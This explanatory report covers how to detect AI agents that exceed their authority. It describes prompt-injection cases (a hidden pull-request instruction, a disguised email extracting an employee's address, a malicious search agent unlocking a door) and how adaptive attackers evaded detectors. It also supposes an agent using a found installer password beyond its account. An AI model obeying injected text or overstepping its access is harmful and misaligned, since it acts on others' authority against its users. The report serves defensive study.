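# Detecting AI Agents That Gain Authority They Should Not Have: Prompt Injection, Deception Between Agents, and Tool Use

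## Agents, permissions and borrowed authority

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to send email, run code or edit records. A person or organisation gives it permissions, but it may use them, or gain others, in ways that nobody with the authority to do so has approved. This can happen because it was misled by text it read, was deceived by another agent, or found a password while working and used it. Security engineers call the general problem privilege escalation, and they had dealt with it in ordinary software for decades before language-model agents existed. Detecting it in agents means recognising, from what an agent reads, writes and does, when an action exceeds the authority of whoever is behind it.

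In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Privilege is the first risk it lists. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. However, even a simple office assistant has to read someone's email, which may contain sensitive information.

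### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. A program around the model, called a harness, turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model gives a final answer.

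Suppose Maria, who runs an office, asks her assistant agent to find an hour next week for a meeting with a supplier and send the invitation. On the first pass, the model requests her calendar, and the harness fetches it. On the second, it requests the supplier's latest email to see which days suit. On the third, it calls the mail tool to send the invitation, and on the fourth, it tells Maria that the meeting is set. By then, the prompt contains Maria's request, her calendar and a message written by an outsider. Each new prompt includes all of the previous one, so the supplier's email stays in the prompt at every later step, at least until the harness condenses a long history to save space.

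Labels divide this stream into parts. In Codex, every item in the initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. System ranks highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. Agents also need a label for tool output, which the model should use as information and never follow as instructions. But the labels are part of the same text, and nothing in the stream enforces them. Models learn to respect them in training.

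How well the training works can be measured. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a passage. The model treated text that sounded like a user's request as a user's request, even when it was labelled as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. This suggests that role labels can influence how a model treats text but don't reliably stop it from following injected instructions.

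### Who may do what

Most of the vocabulary for access control dates from when people shared mainframes. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so the unit of accountability. For AI agents, the term has to broaden slightly to include any person, organisation or agent whose permissions or instructions bear on an action. Maria and her employer are both principals, and the assistant may be one too if it has its own account.

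A permission is what the access-control system allows a principal to do. Reading a calendar and changing it require separate permissions. Authority is broader and includes everything a principal can actually cause to happen, including through others who act for it. The supplier has no permissions on Maria's calendar, but if a sentence in the supplier's email can get the assistant to delete Thursday's appointments, the supplier has authority over the calendar, borrowed from Maria.

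Software checks permissions through credentials, which are passwords, secret keys or tokens that a program presents to prove who it is or what it may do. Agents use keys and tokens to reach services and one another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal those that organisations leave unchanged for long periods, share among several agents or guard badly. Anyone who presents a stolen token then looks like the agent to the service that receives it.

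Delegation means handing a task to another agent along with some of the authority to do it. Maria delegates to her assistant, which may in turn ask a facilities agent to book the room. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, propose building on OAuth, an existing standard under which a service accepts a token as proof of authorization. They also want systems to link each agent to a specific user, so that when the facilities agent books a room for Maria, the record shows that it acted on her behalf. Among other questions, they ask the public how best to handle such "on behalf of" cases.

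The principle of least privilege holds that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. For Maria's meeting, the agent would need only to read her calendar and the supplier's emails and to send one invitation. The joint guidance gives two examples of excessive permissions: a calendar bot that can access all meeting data instead of just the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Carelessness explains some of this, but Booth and colleagues raise the harder problem of how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions an agent will need. People want agents precisely for loosely specified work, so an administrator will tend to grant enough permissions for the broadest task the agent might face, which is more than it needs for any narrower task.

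### Escalation in ordinary computing

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the older forms of privilege escalation before turning to agents, for which researchers still define the term in several ways. On a multi-user computer, vertical escalation means gaining higher rights, as when an ordinary user exploits a bug to obtain the administrator's powers. Horizontal escalation means reaching the resources of another user of the same rank, such as a colleague's files.

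Another form, collusion, appeared on phones and needs no bug of this kind. Two apps combine permissions that are harmless separately. In an example from Ji and colleagues, one app can access the user's Gmail credentials and passes them to a second app, which has internet access and sends them out. Neither app could do this alone. A monitor that inspects the apps one at a time will find each acting within its permissions. To detect the problem, it has to follow the data from one app to the other.

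An app can also exceed its own permissions by using a more privileged app that is not colluding with it. Ji and colleagues describe an app that lacks permission to read the phone's location but obtains the location through the system settings app, which has that permission. This pattern is called the confused deputy.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff later made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in STAT, another file in SYSX. To let it write there, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a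 program write to files in its own directory.

The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

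No part of the system had malfunctioned. Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever another was added. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct until the staff granted the licence for a purpose unrelated to debugging.

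Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence. It was supposed to use the licence when writing statistics and the user's authority when writing debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by choosing one of the two before opening a file. Used properly, this would have made the request for BILL fail. But some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and the system also had forms of authority that did not concern files.

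Hardy came to prefer capabilities as the remedy. Saltzer and Schroeder had defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. It both identifies the file and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give it another for the debugging file. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for that file to give the compiler, and typing its name would have no effect.

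Maria's assistant is in the same position as the compiler, except that more than two parties supply the words. Suppose the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward a rival's quotation. The assistant sends the request, and the mail server accepts it because the assistant's token is valid and permits forwarding Maria's mail. As at Tymshare, the server checks only whether the deputy has permission, not on whose behalf it is acting. This can be hard to detect from audit logs. In the joint guidance's scenario, an attacker works through a company's procurement agent to alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because every entry carries the name of a trusted agent.

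There is disagreement about how far the old remedies apply to agents. Quarkslab, a security company, built a demonstration medical assistant with a tool that returned the file of any patient whose number it received. A logged-in patient could therefore read another patient's history by asking for that patient's number, which is a horizontal privilege escalation. Instructing the model to serve only the current patient stopped the direct request, but the attack worked again when the request was hidden in a document. It failed once Quarkslab changed the tool to check the number against the logged-in user's identity. The demonstration used a small model from early 2024, so it is a poor guide to how often a current model would obey such a request. The missing check would be a flaw with any model, however, and Quarkslab concludes that the confused deputy is an authorization problem that should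 be solved in the tools.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is less hopeful. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that careful design can reduce the risk but not remove it. The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. A check in the tool works when someone can state the rule without knowing why the agent is acting, such as a rule that patients may see only their own records. But Maria is allowed to forward her own mail, so no rule about her permissions can separate the message she wanted forwarded from the one the supplier wanted forwarded.

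### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The supplier's trick is a prompt injection, which is text from a third party that makes a model do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, with the model in place of the person who opens the email. The injection is indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page or a message. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate who never uses the system hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model. Swaney (2024) reports that NIST defines this as a user entering a prompt that causes unintended or unauthorized actions.

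That definition is similar to that of jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get past the model's safety training, for instance to obtain instructions it would normally refuse to give. NIST's 2024 taxonomy counted jailbreaks as direct prompt injections. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, called this a misclassification. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, published on maxime.sh, quotes him as saying that an attack is only an injection if an application has joined trusted text with untrusted text. The two can overlap, as when a user attacks a company's public chatbot by imitating the company's own instructions, but the distinction matters for detection. Jailbreaks usually involve requests for something objectionable, which a filter can look for. An injected instruction may call for ordinary office work, such as forwarding a quotation,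 and be wrong only because of where the instruction came from.

Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the input as an instruction. David C sees no equivalent fix for language models, because a model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. What an attacker gains then depends on what the agent can access. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Maria's assistant has all three and would struggle to arrange a meeting by email without them.

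### Detection and its errors

Prevention removes or reduces the opportunity for an attack, for example when an administrator withholds a token, a programmer adds a check to a tool, or a developer trains the model to resist. Detection means judging from evidence that an attack or unauthorised action is present, and it may lead to a block, a question to the user or only a log entry. Ji and colleagues prefer fixed rules on what agents may do, because a machine-learning detector gives the attacker another model to fool. David C also puts design first, but recommends logging inputs, outputs and tool calls, since attackers will probably need several tries and their failed calls can reveal them. Detection matters most where permissions don't prevent misuse, as with the mail that Maria is free to forward.

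A detector can be wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate. Imagine that Maria's office receives 1,000 emails in a month and that 20 of them contain an injection. A detector sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails with an injection | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless emails | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector misses, here 2 of 20, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Even at 5%, 49 of the 67 alarms are false because harmless emails are so much more common, and a person who has to review every alarm may soon stop looking closely.

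Many studies instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal. If the office blocks every flagged email and the agent ignores one of the two that got through, the attack success rate is 1 in 20, or 5%, although the detector missed 10%. None of these figures accounts for repeated attempts. If a detector has a 10% chance of missing each injection, independently of the others, an attacker who sends seven has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one past it. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer.

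## What counts as an agent exceeding its authority

To measure how often a detector is wrong, someone must first sort the test cases into harmful and harmless. Some cases are easy to sort. Maria's supplier, for example, had no right to the rival's quotation. Others depend on the definition of privilege escalation. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) uses the term for text that a harness presents to the model at a higher rank than the text had originally, such as tool output that later appears as a message from the user, whether or not the agent acts on it. Three other definitions concern the agent's actions. One compares an action with the permissions of the account in use, another with the needs of the user's task, and the third with the permissions of everyone who influenced the agent.

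### A guest's message

Ji and colleagues test attacks on agents in a smart home, and their example is also useful for comparing the definitions. One agent controls the home's devices for the owner and guests. It can take messages and read them aloud, open the front door, and give people access to the door. Guests may leave messages but are not authorized to use the door tools.

Suppose the owner asks the agent to read out the guests' recent messages, and one of them contains an instruction to open the front door. The agent takes this for a request and opens the door. It used the owner's permission to carry out the guest's instruction, as happened when a user at Tymshare gave Hardy's compiler the name of the billing file. Ji and colleagues tried versions of this attack against three published defences and got past all three.

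### Checking the account

Conventionally, an agent exceeds its authority when it takes, or tries to take, an action that the access-control system does not allow for the account it is using. A detector built on this definition needs only a list of permissions and a log of requests. It can report every refused request and every request that succeeded without the required permission. The second case suggests a bug or a wrong setting.

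In the smart home, the lock receives a request from the owner's account. The owner is allowed to open the door, so the check passes.

The lock's permission check can block a guest who directly asks the agent to open the door, provided that the agent makes the request under the guest's account. If the agent uses one account for the whole household, the check can't distinguish a guest from the owner. Quarkslab's medical assistant had the same weakness at first.

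### Comparing the action with the task

Ji and colleagues apply the principle of least privilege to each request instead of each account. An agent escalates its privilege when it does anything beyond what the user's request requires.

In their notation, q is the user's request and T_q is the smallest set of actions that will fulfil it. A run passes through a series of states, S_0 to S_n. In each state, the agents receive new material, such as the result of a tool call, and may request further actions. The symbol τ_a stands for an action that agent a requests. Agent a has escalated its privilege if, in any of these states, it requests an action for which

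τ_a ∉ T_q

The symbol ∉ means "is not a member of". When the owner asks to hear the messages, T_q contains only the call that reads them. Opening the door is not in T_q, so it is an escalation even if the owner is allowed to open it.

An action here includes its arguments, the details that the agent fills in when it calls a tool. In another of Ji and colleagues' tests, the owner asks the agent to grant door access to a daughter, whose ID is in a recent message. An attacker has added text to the message that makes the agent use the attacker's ID instead. The agent calls the two tools the owner would expect, in the right order, but grants access to the attacker. A detector that checked only tool names would miss this. It is an escalation under the definition because the only grant in T_q is the one to the daughter.

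To find out how an attacker could cause such actions, Ji and colleagues went through every type of input and action in their model. They arrived at five routes:

1. Direct prompt injection arrives in a malicious user's request.
2. Indirect prompt injection arrives in the result of a tool call.
3. In retrieval poisoning, the attacker plants the instruction in a database where the agent looks up background information.
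4. In a confused deputy attack, one agent sends an instruction to another agent, which carries it out with its own permissions.
5. An untrusted agent from a third party uses its tools for actions that nobody authorised.

Ji and colleagues demonstrated the confused deputy attack with an agent that controls a smart lock. The user installs a third-party search agent, whose hidden standing instructions tell it to have the front door unlocked before each search. When the user searches, the search agent messages the other agents, and the lock agent unlocks the door. The search agent has no access to the lock, so its activity would look like an ordinary search to a monitor that checked only its tool calls. But the definition counts messages between agents as actions, and the search needed neither the message nor the unlocking, so both are escalations.

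All five routes involve an attacker. Ji and colleagues limit their scope by assuming that agents escalate only when hostile outside input prompts them to. But the definition also covers an agent that goes beyond its task on its own initiative.

### Checking everyone who influenced the action

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) defines an action as privilege escalation if any principal who influenced it lacks permission for it. The definition does not refer to the task.

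Their definition concerns a single event, in which an agent carries out action a at time t during a run e. The set I_sem(e, a) contains every principal who influenced that action. A principal u belongs to it if u is a recorded author of some piece of information on which the action depended. The action may depend on information for its content, as when the agent copies an ID into a call, or for its direction, as when a message leads the agent to choose one tool over another. P_t(u, a) means that u has permission for the action at time t. The event is an escalation if

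there is a u in I_sem(e, a) for whom P_t(u, a) is false.

When the door opens, I_sem contains the owner, who asked to hear the messages, and the guest, who wrote the one that led to the action. Of the two, only the owner is permitted to open the door, so the event is an escalation. Nobody has to decide whether the message was an injection or the guest meant harm. The time of the action matters because permissions change. If the guest had permission until noon, opening the door in response to the same message would be an escalation at one but not at eleven.

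A person can influence an agent's action by supplying just one value that the agent uses. In an example from Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a report by Ben. Ben's report determines only the value the agent enters, not which tool it uses or which record it updates. Because Ben has still influenced the update, it is permissible only if he and Ava are both allowed to make it.

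This definition requires a detector to know who wrote what, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that analyzing the text, however skillfully, cannot replace that knowledge. They imagine two runs in which the model sees the same text and the user makes the same request. In one, the text comes from someone with permission for the resulting action, and in the other, it comes from an attacker without permission. A detector that sees only the text and the request, and always gives the same answer to the same input, will either allow the attacker's action or block the legitimate one. The argument applies to any classifier that looks for suspicious wording, however accurate it is on average.

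### Changing the case

The guest's message separates the conventional check from the two newer definitions. To separate those from each other, the case has to change.

Suppose guests may switch on the hall light, and the guest's message asks for that instead of the door. The owner has again asked only to hear the messages, but the agent also switches on the light. This is an escalation under Ji and colleagues' definition, because T_q doesn't include the light, but not under Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's, because the owner and the guest may both use the switch. The agent did obey an injection, but the guest could have got the same result by walking into the hall.

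Suppose the owner tells the agent to read the latest message and do whatever it asks, and in that message the guest asks the agent to open the door. Ji and colleagues describe T_q both as what the request requires and as what the user intends, which may differ here. Taken literally, the request requires the agent to open the door, but an owner who expected the guest to want more heating did not intend that. Under the influence definition, opening the door is more clearly an escalation, because the guest lacks permission. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt discuss a similar case in which Ava writes a document and asks an agent to follow it. The same instruction can be secure if no attacker can write in the document but is unsafe if one can.

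The owner could still give the guest permission. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider delegation secure when the grant is explicit, is recorded, and gives no more authority than the person making it has. "The guest may open the front door this afternoon" would qualify, but "Do whatever the message asks" would not, because it names no action.

Finally, suppose there is no guest. The owner asks the agent to turn up the heating, but the heating service briefly fails. Instead of trying again, the agent finds the heating installer's password in a note the owner once saved, logs in as the installer and changes the setting. The conventional check passes because the installer's account has the permission. Under Ji and colleagues' definition this is an escalation, because retrying with the usual account would have worked. But if only the installer's account could have changed the heating, a literal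 reader could argue that T_q included it.

Under the influence definition, whether there is an escalation depends on who counts as a principal. If only the owner counts, there is none, because the owner made the request, wrote the note and is allowed to change the heating. If the agent also counts, with permission only for what its own account can do, there is one. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat agents as principals, but they don't model agents that delegate to or observe one another. If the agent uses the password to change a safety limit that only the installer is allowed to change, that is an escalation even if the agent doesn't count, because the owner influenced the action and lacks permission for it.

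The table adds two simpler cases, a request for the door from the owner and one from a guest.

| What happens | Account in use | Needs of the task | Permissions of everyone who influenced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for the door, and the agent opens it | No escalation | No escalation | No escalation |
| A guest asks for the door, and the agent tries to open it under the guest's account | Escalation | No escalation, if T_q follows the guest's request | Escalation |
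| The owner asks to hear a guest's message, and it leads the agent to open the door | No escalation | Escalation | Escalation |
| The same, but the message leads the agent to switch on a light that guests may use | No escalation | Escalation | No escalation |
| The owner says to do whatever the message asks, and it asks for the door | No escalation | No escalation if taken literally | Escalation |
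| The agent uses the installer's password to turn up the heating | No escalation | Escalation, if the usual account would have worked | No escalation, unless the agent counts as a principal without this permission |

T_q contains whatever the user's request requires, but the formula doesn't test whether the user is entitled to it. If a guest directly asks for the door to be opened, opening it becomes part of the task. Whoever specifies T_q could leave out anything the user isn't allowed to have, but would then be relying on the conventional check as well.

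### What each definition misses

The conventional check misses confused deputies, such as Hardy's compiler in the 1980s. In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale gives a current example. A user asks an agent to summarise a PDF, and hidden text in the file makes the agent change a customer's email address to the attacker's and start a password reset. Nobody asked for the change, yet every credential is valid and narrowly scoped, and the record of who delegated what to whom is intact.

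The check is also applied to one request at a time, so it misses combinations like that of the two colluding phone apps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a sequence of calls that are each authorised but together go beyond what anyone meant to allow. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's definition has some of the same weakness. It too applies to each action separately, so a sequence passes if everyone involved may take each step. They treat collusion between two principals who each have permission as a separate policy question.

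Ji and colleagues' definition is hard to apply because the detector isn't given a list of the actions in T_q. They acknowledge that the set is often not known in advance and say that an "oracle", an imagined judge with the right answer, defines it. Their own defence, SEAgent, therefore applies preset rules about how information may flow and does not try to compute T_q.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that deriving an agent's limits from the user's words can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may itself ask for too broad a scope. Besides the choice of tool, the limits have to cover whether the current step needs the tool at all, which recipient or file it applies to, how much data comes back to the model, and how much authority passes to any other agent that helps.

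Even an ideal judge might find more than one right answer to what a task requires. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permissions that Google and Microsoft list for operations in their services. More than one minimal set of permissions was enough for 29.8–33.3% of the tasks in Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface for reaching data in its services, and for 3.2% of the Google tasks. The alternatives always authorised different operations. These figures cover only permissions, but the same problem can arise with actions. To let a daughter in, the agent could open the door once or grant her access to it. Either would work, and neither is a smaller version of the other. A detector that accepts only one would report an agent that chose the other.

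Applying the minimum strictly would also produce many alarms about harmless actions. An agent that checks the calendar before replying to a message may not have needed to, but few owners would object. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call such steps incidental goal actions, meaning that the task doesn't require them but they contribute to it. Agents also commonly use more privilege than they need when there is no attack. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites results from a benchmark called ToolPrivBench, in which models often chose a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would have worked, and did so more often after a temporary failure. An administrator may well want to know about this, but if a detector reports it in the same way as a guest opening the door, the serious cases will be harder to find.

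Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out a different gap in their influence definition, which is that attackers can do damage with authority they already hold. For example, an accounts clerk with permission to approve payments hides an instruction in a shared document. A colleague with the same permission asks an agent to summarise the document, and the agent approves a payment to the clerk's friend. Both people who influenced the payment had permission to approve it, so under the influence definition there was no escalation. Ji and colleagues' definition would cover the case, because summarising a document doesn't require a payment.

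Whether an action counts as escalation also depends on how the access-control system describes it. Maria's supplier, like almost everyone, is allowed to send email, so there is no escalation if the system records the forwarded quotation only as "send an email", but there is if it records "send an email from Maria's account". Buckley and Schroeder de Witt note that permission for a kind of action doesn't make the recipient or the amount safe, and they leave such details to a separate check. If an organisation's permissions are too generous, the definition will also allow too much.

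When permissions are precise, the definition may forbid useful work. When the owner asks the agent to grant access to the daughter whose ID is in a message, the daughter may have written the message herself, with no attacker involved. She has then influenced the grant without having permission to grant access, so under the definition the agent may not do what the owner asked. Maria's first request has the same problem. The supplier wrote in an email which days would suit, but the supplier may not send invitations from Maria's account, so the definition counts arranging the meeting as a privilege escalation.

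Buckley and Schroeder de Witt offer two ways to reduce this drawback. The first is for an agent to carry out sensitive actions before it reads material from people with fewer permissions, or to read that material in a separate run. This doesn't help Maria, because her invitation depends on what the supplier wrote. The second is delegation, which would let Maria authorise the supplier to choose a time within limits. Conflux, their proposed defence, includes a design for such delegation but does not yet allow it in operation.

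Each of the two newer definitions covers some of the other's gaps. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that when several actions are allowed, identifying the right one requires some knowledge of the task as well as authorship and permissions, because two tasks can involve the same people and permissions but require different actions. A detector that reported anything either definition counts as an escalation would report every case in the table except the owner's own request, which is harmless. Those reports would include the unneeded look at the calendar and the invitation to the supplier, so the detector's false-positive rate on ordinary office work could be high.

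### OWASP's category

Security teams often classify incidents with lists published by OWASP, a community that produces software security guidance. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a list of ten risks for applications built on agents, with input from more than 100 contributors. The third entry is Identity and Privilege Abuse. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the project's leaders, describes it as an agent inheriting more authority than it should have. This can happen through stored credentials, inherited roles or delegation that passes on more than anyone intended.

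In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding agent holds a powerful token for GitHub, a service that stores source code. During a handover, the token leaks to a coordinating agent that should have fewer privileges. An attacker then sends the coordinating agent a request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private repository or make it public. Because the token is valid, the action passes the conventional check unless that check also establishes which agent is presenting the token. The influence definition covers this case because the attacker had no permission. The task definition has trouble here, as it did with the guest who asks for the door, because the attacker made the request and the action fulfils it.

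OWASP's category groups cases by how the agent came to hold its authority and gives no test for judging a particular action. The agent that used the installer's password fits the category reasonably well, but the case of the guest's message does not, because the agent had only the authority the owner meant it to have. That case is closer to the first entry on the list, Agent Goal Hijack, which covers agents that someone has steered towards other aims. The second entry, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, which covers harmful use of tools the agent is entitled to use, could also apply.

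Even people who know the list well draw the boundaries between its categories differently. Kale places the confused deputy under Agent Goal Hijack, while Sotiropoulos uses the term for the agent with the leaked token, under Identity and Privilege Abuse. An organisation that searched its incident records only for the privilege category could therefore miss many of the cases that Ji and colleagues, or Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, would call privilege escalation.

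## Prompt injection and detecting it in what an agent reads

The guest's message and the supplier's email work the same way. The attacker places an instruction where the agent is likely to look. The harness retrieves it, usually through an ordinary tool call, and adds it to the prompt. The model treats the text as an instruction when it should treat it as information, and the agent acts on it with the permissions of the user it works for.

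### A pull request with a hidden instruction

*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a prompt injection weakness in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. To change shared code, a programmer opens a pull request, which contains the proposed change and a description of it. A colleague reviews the request and may ask a coding agent to help.

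The attacker hides an instruction in the description of a pull request. When a reviewer asks the agent to look at the pull request, the agent fetches the description, and the hidden text enters the prompt along with the reviewer's words. If the model follows the instruction, the agent opens sensitive data using the reviewer's permissions. The attacker only needs to be able to write a description and doesn't need an account with access to the data.

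Some tools use spotlighting, which marks or transforms outside text after it is retrieved and before the model reads it, to help the model tell that text apart from instructions. Pull request descriptions reached the model without this safeguard.

Spotlighting might not have been enough, though. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version that puts markers around outside text. It ran four standard attacks against agents using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. At least one attack succeeded in 54.5% of scenarios without any defence and in 51.5% with the markers. Repeating the user's request reduced this to 29.9%.

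Microsoft found a similar weakness in Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in automated GitHub workflows. Text that an outsider wrote in an issue, comment or pull request could expose the workflow's secrets, such as the keys it uses to reach other services. The agent got its authority from the automated workflow instead of from a reviewer.

### From commands to business messages

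Early injections were often crude. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how an attacker could edit a Wikipedia article to include instructions for visiting agents, which models not trained for such surroundings often followed. Other attacks told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. As models got better at resisting these, attackers adapted. The most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster gives someone a plausible reason to do something they shouldn't.

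OpenAI gives the example of an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. It lists two ordinary tasks, finishing some role descriptions and checking budgets with the finance team, and a third, which is to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox. The email then claims that the recipient's AI assistant is fully authorised to look up employee profiles, and tells it to submit the name and address to a supposed compliance system.

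In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about the company's process for new employees. Such a broad request helps the attacker because looking up an employee's profile could plausibly be part of the research, whereas the same lookup would seem much stranger if the user had only asked when the next meeting was. The 50% figure comes from one email and one request, so it doesn't establish the success rate of disguised injections in general.

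The simplest detectors look for known phrases, so they catch far fewer disguised attacks than open ones. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested a detector made only of handwritten text patterns on 8,276 attack prompts from three published test sets. It caught about 92% of the attacks that openly tried to override the model's instructions, but only 35–45% of the subtler ones that lacked the usual keywords.

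### Classifiers trained on text

A trained classifier can learn signs of injection that a programmer wouldn't think to write down as a pattern. It splits a passage into tokens and runs them through a small neural network, which scores how likely the passage is to contain an injection. If the score exceeds a threshold, the harness can block the passage or raise an alarm. Meta's classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, far fewer than the models that run agents have. The security company ProtectAI made a similar classifier by fine-tuning DeBERTa, a small language model.

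The training data consists of labelled examples. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a request to summarise the day's agenda, labelled harmless, and a message telling the model to ignore its instructions and email its credentials to a stranger, labelled as an injection.

Classifiers can do very well on examples like those they were trained on. Munirathinam cites PromptSentinel-X, whose developer reported 98.5% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.5% on 465 test examples. Munirathinam attributes such low rates to the close match between training and test data.

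The errors grow on other material. When Shi and colleagues used ProtectAI's classifier to screen their agents' tool results, it flagged 28% of harmless results and missed 22% of those with injections. Because of the false alarms, agents under attack completed 30% of their users' tasks with the classifier, compared with 64% with no defence.

Some false alarms occur because harmless text contains phrases that are common in attacks. If Maria subscribes to a newsletter about computer security, an issue that warns about prompt injection may contain phrases that a classifier has been trained to flag. PIGuard's developers trained their classifier to avoid this mistake and released a test set of harmless texts containing such phrases. In tests reported in *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), PIGuard flagged only 0.7% of harmless passages but missed 70% of injections.

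Long documents also cause false alarms when a classifier checks them in segments. Many small classifiers can read only a limited amount of text at once, so Zou and colleagues split long documents into segments and flagged the whole document if any segment looked suspicious. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, independently of one another, it will flag about 40% of harmless documents with 50 segments.

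DataSentinel detects injections with a language model deliberately trained to be easy to hijack. It instructs the model to repeat a secret key while processing the suspect passage. If the passage contains an instruction, the model is likely to follow it and fail to produce the key, and DataSentinel then flags the passage. The model is trained through a contest between an attacker who adapts injections to avoid detection and a defender who adjusts the model to catch them.

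In a small study, Munirathinam tested text-scanning detectors against adaptive attackers. One detector, which compares a passage with known attacks and allows for synonyms, caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none of 20 once the attacker knew which synonyms it recognised. Another looks for sudden changes in writing style, and its detection rate fell from 100% to zero. A combination of detectors still caught 14 of the 20 attacks that had defeated the style detector, and all 20 when a trained classifier was added. This is some evidence for combining methods, but the attacker had designed those attacks to defeat only the style detector.

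### A second language model

PromptArmor needs no training. Shi and colleagues ask an ordinary language model to check each tool result before the agent's model reads it. They call this second model the guardrail, and it can be the same model that runs the agent. It works as follows:

1. The guardrail receives the tool result and a prompt asking whether it contains an injection. It can also use the user's request to look for instructions that don't fit.
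2. If it finds an injection, it copies out the injected text.
3. A program searches the tool result for the copied words in the same order, allowing other characters between them because the copy often differs in spacing or punctuation.
4. The program deletes the matching text and passes the rest to the agent.

Deleting the injection lets the agent continue with the user's task. If the supplier's email contains possible dates and an instruction to forward a rival's quotation, Maria's assistant can still use the dates after the instruction is deleted.

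Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo, a published benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, office work and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It pairs users' tasks with attackers' goals in 629 scenarios. Results depended heavily on the guardrail:

| Guardrail | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 54.53% |
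| GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 6.84% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% |

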